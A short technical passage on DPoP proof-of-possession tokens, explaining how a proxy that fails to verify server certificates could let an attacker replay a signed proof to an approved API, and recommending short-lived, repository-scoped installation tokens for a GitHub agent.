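An attacker who receives a whole request also gets its proof. GitHub or any other API will reject a proof that names attacker.example. But if a faulty proxy signs a proof for the approved API and then connects to the attacker's server, the attacker could forward that proof to the real API, which hasn't received its identifier before. The attacker could also change the body and query string, which the proof doesn't cover, but not the method or path. The proxy therefore still needs to verify the server's certificate before it sends anything.

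DPoP works only if the service supports it. For the GitHub agent, the best available substitute is still a short-lived installation token that is limited to `example/app` and can't manage keys.
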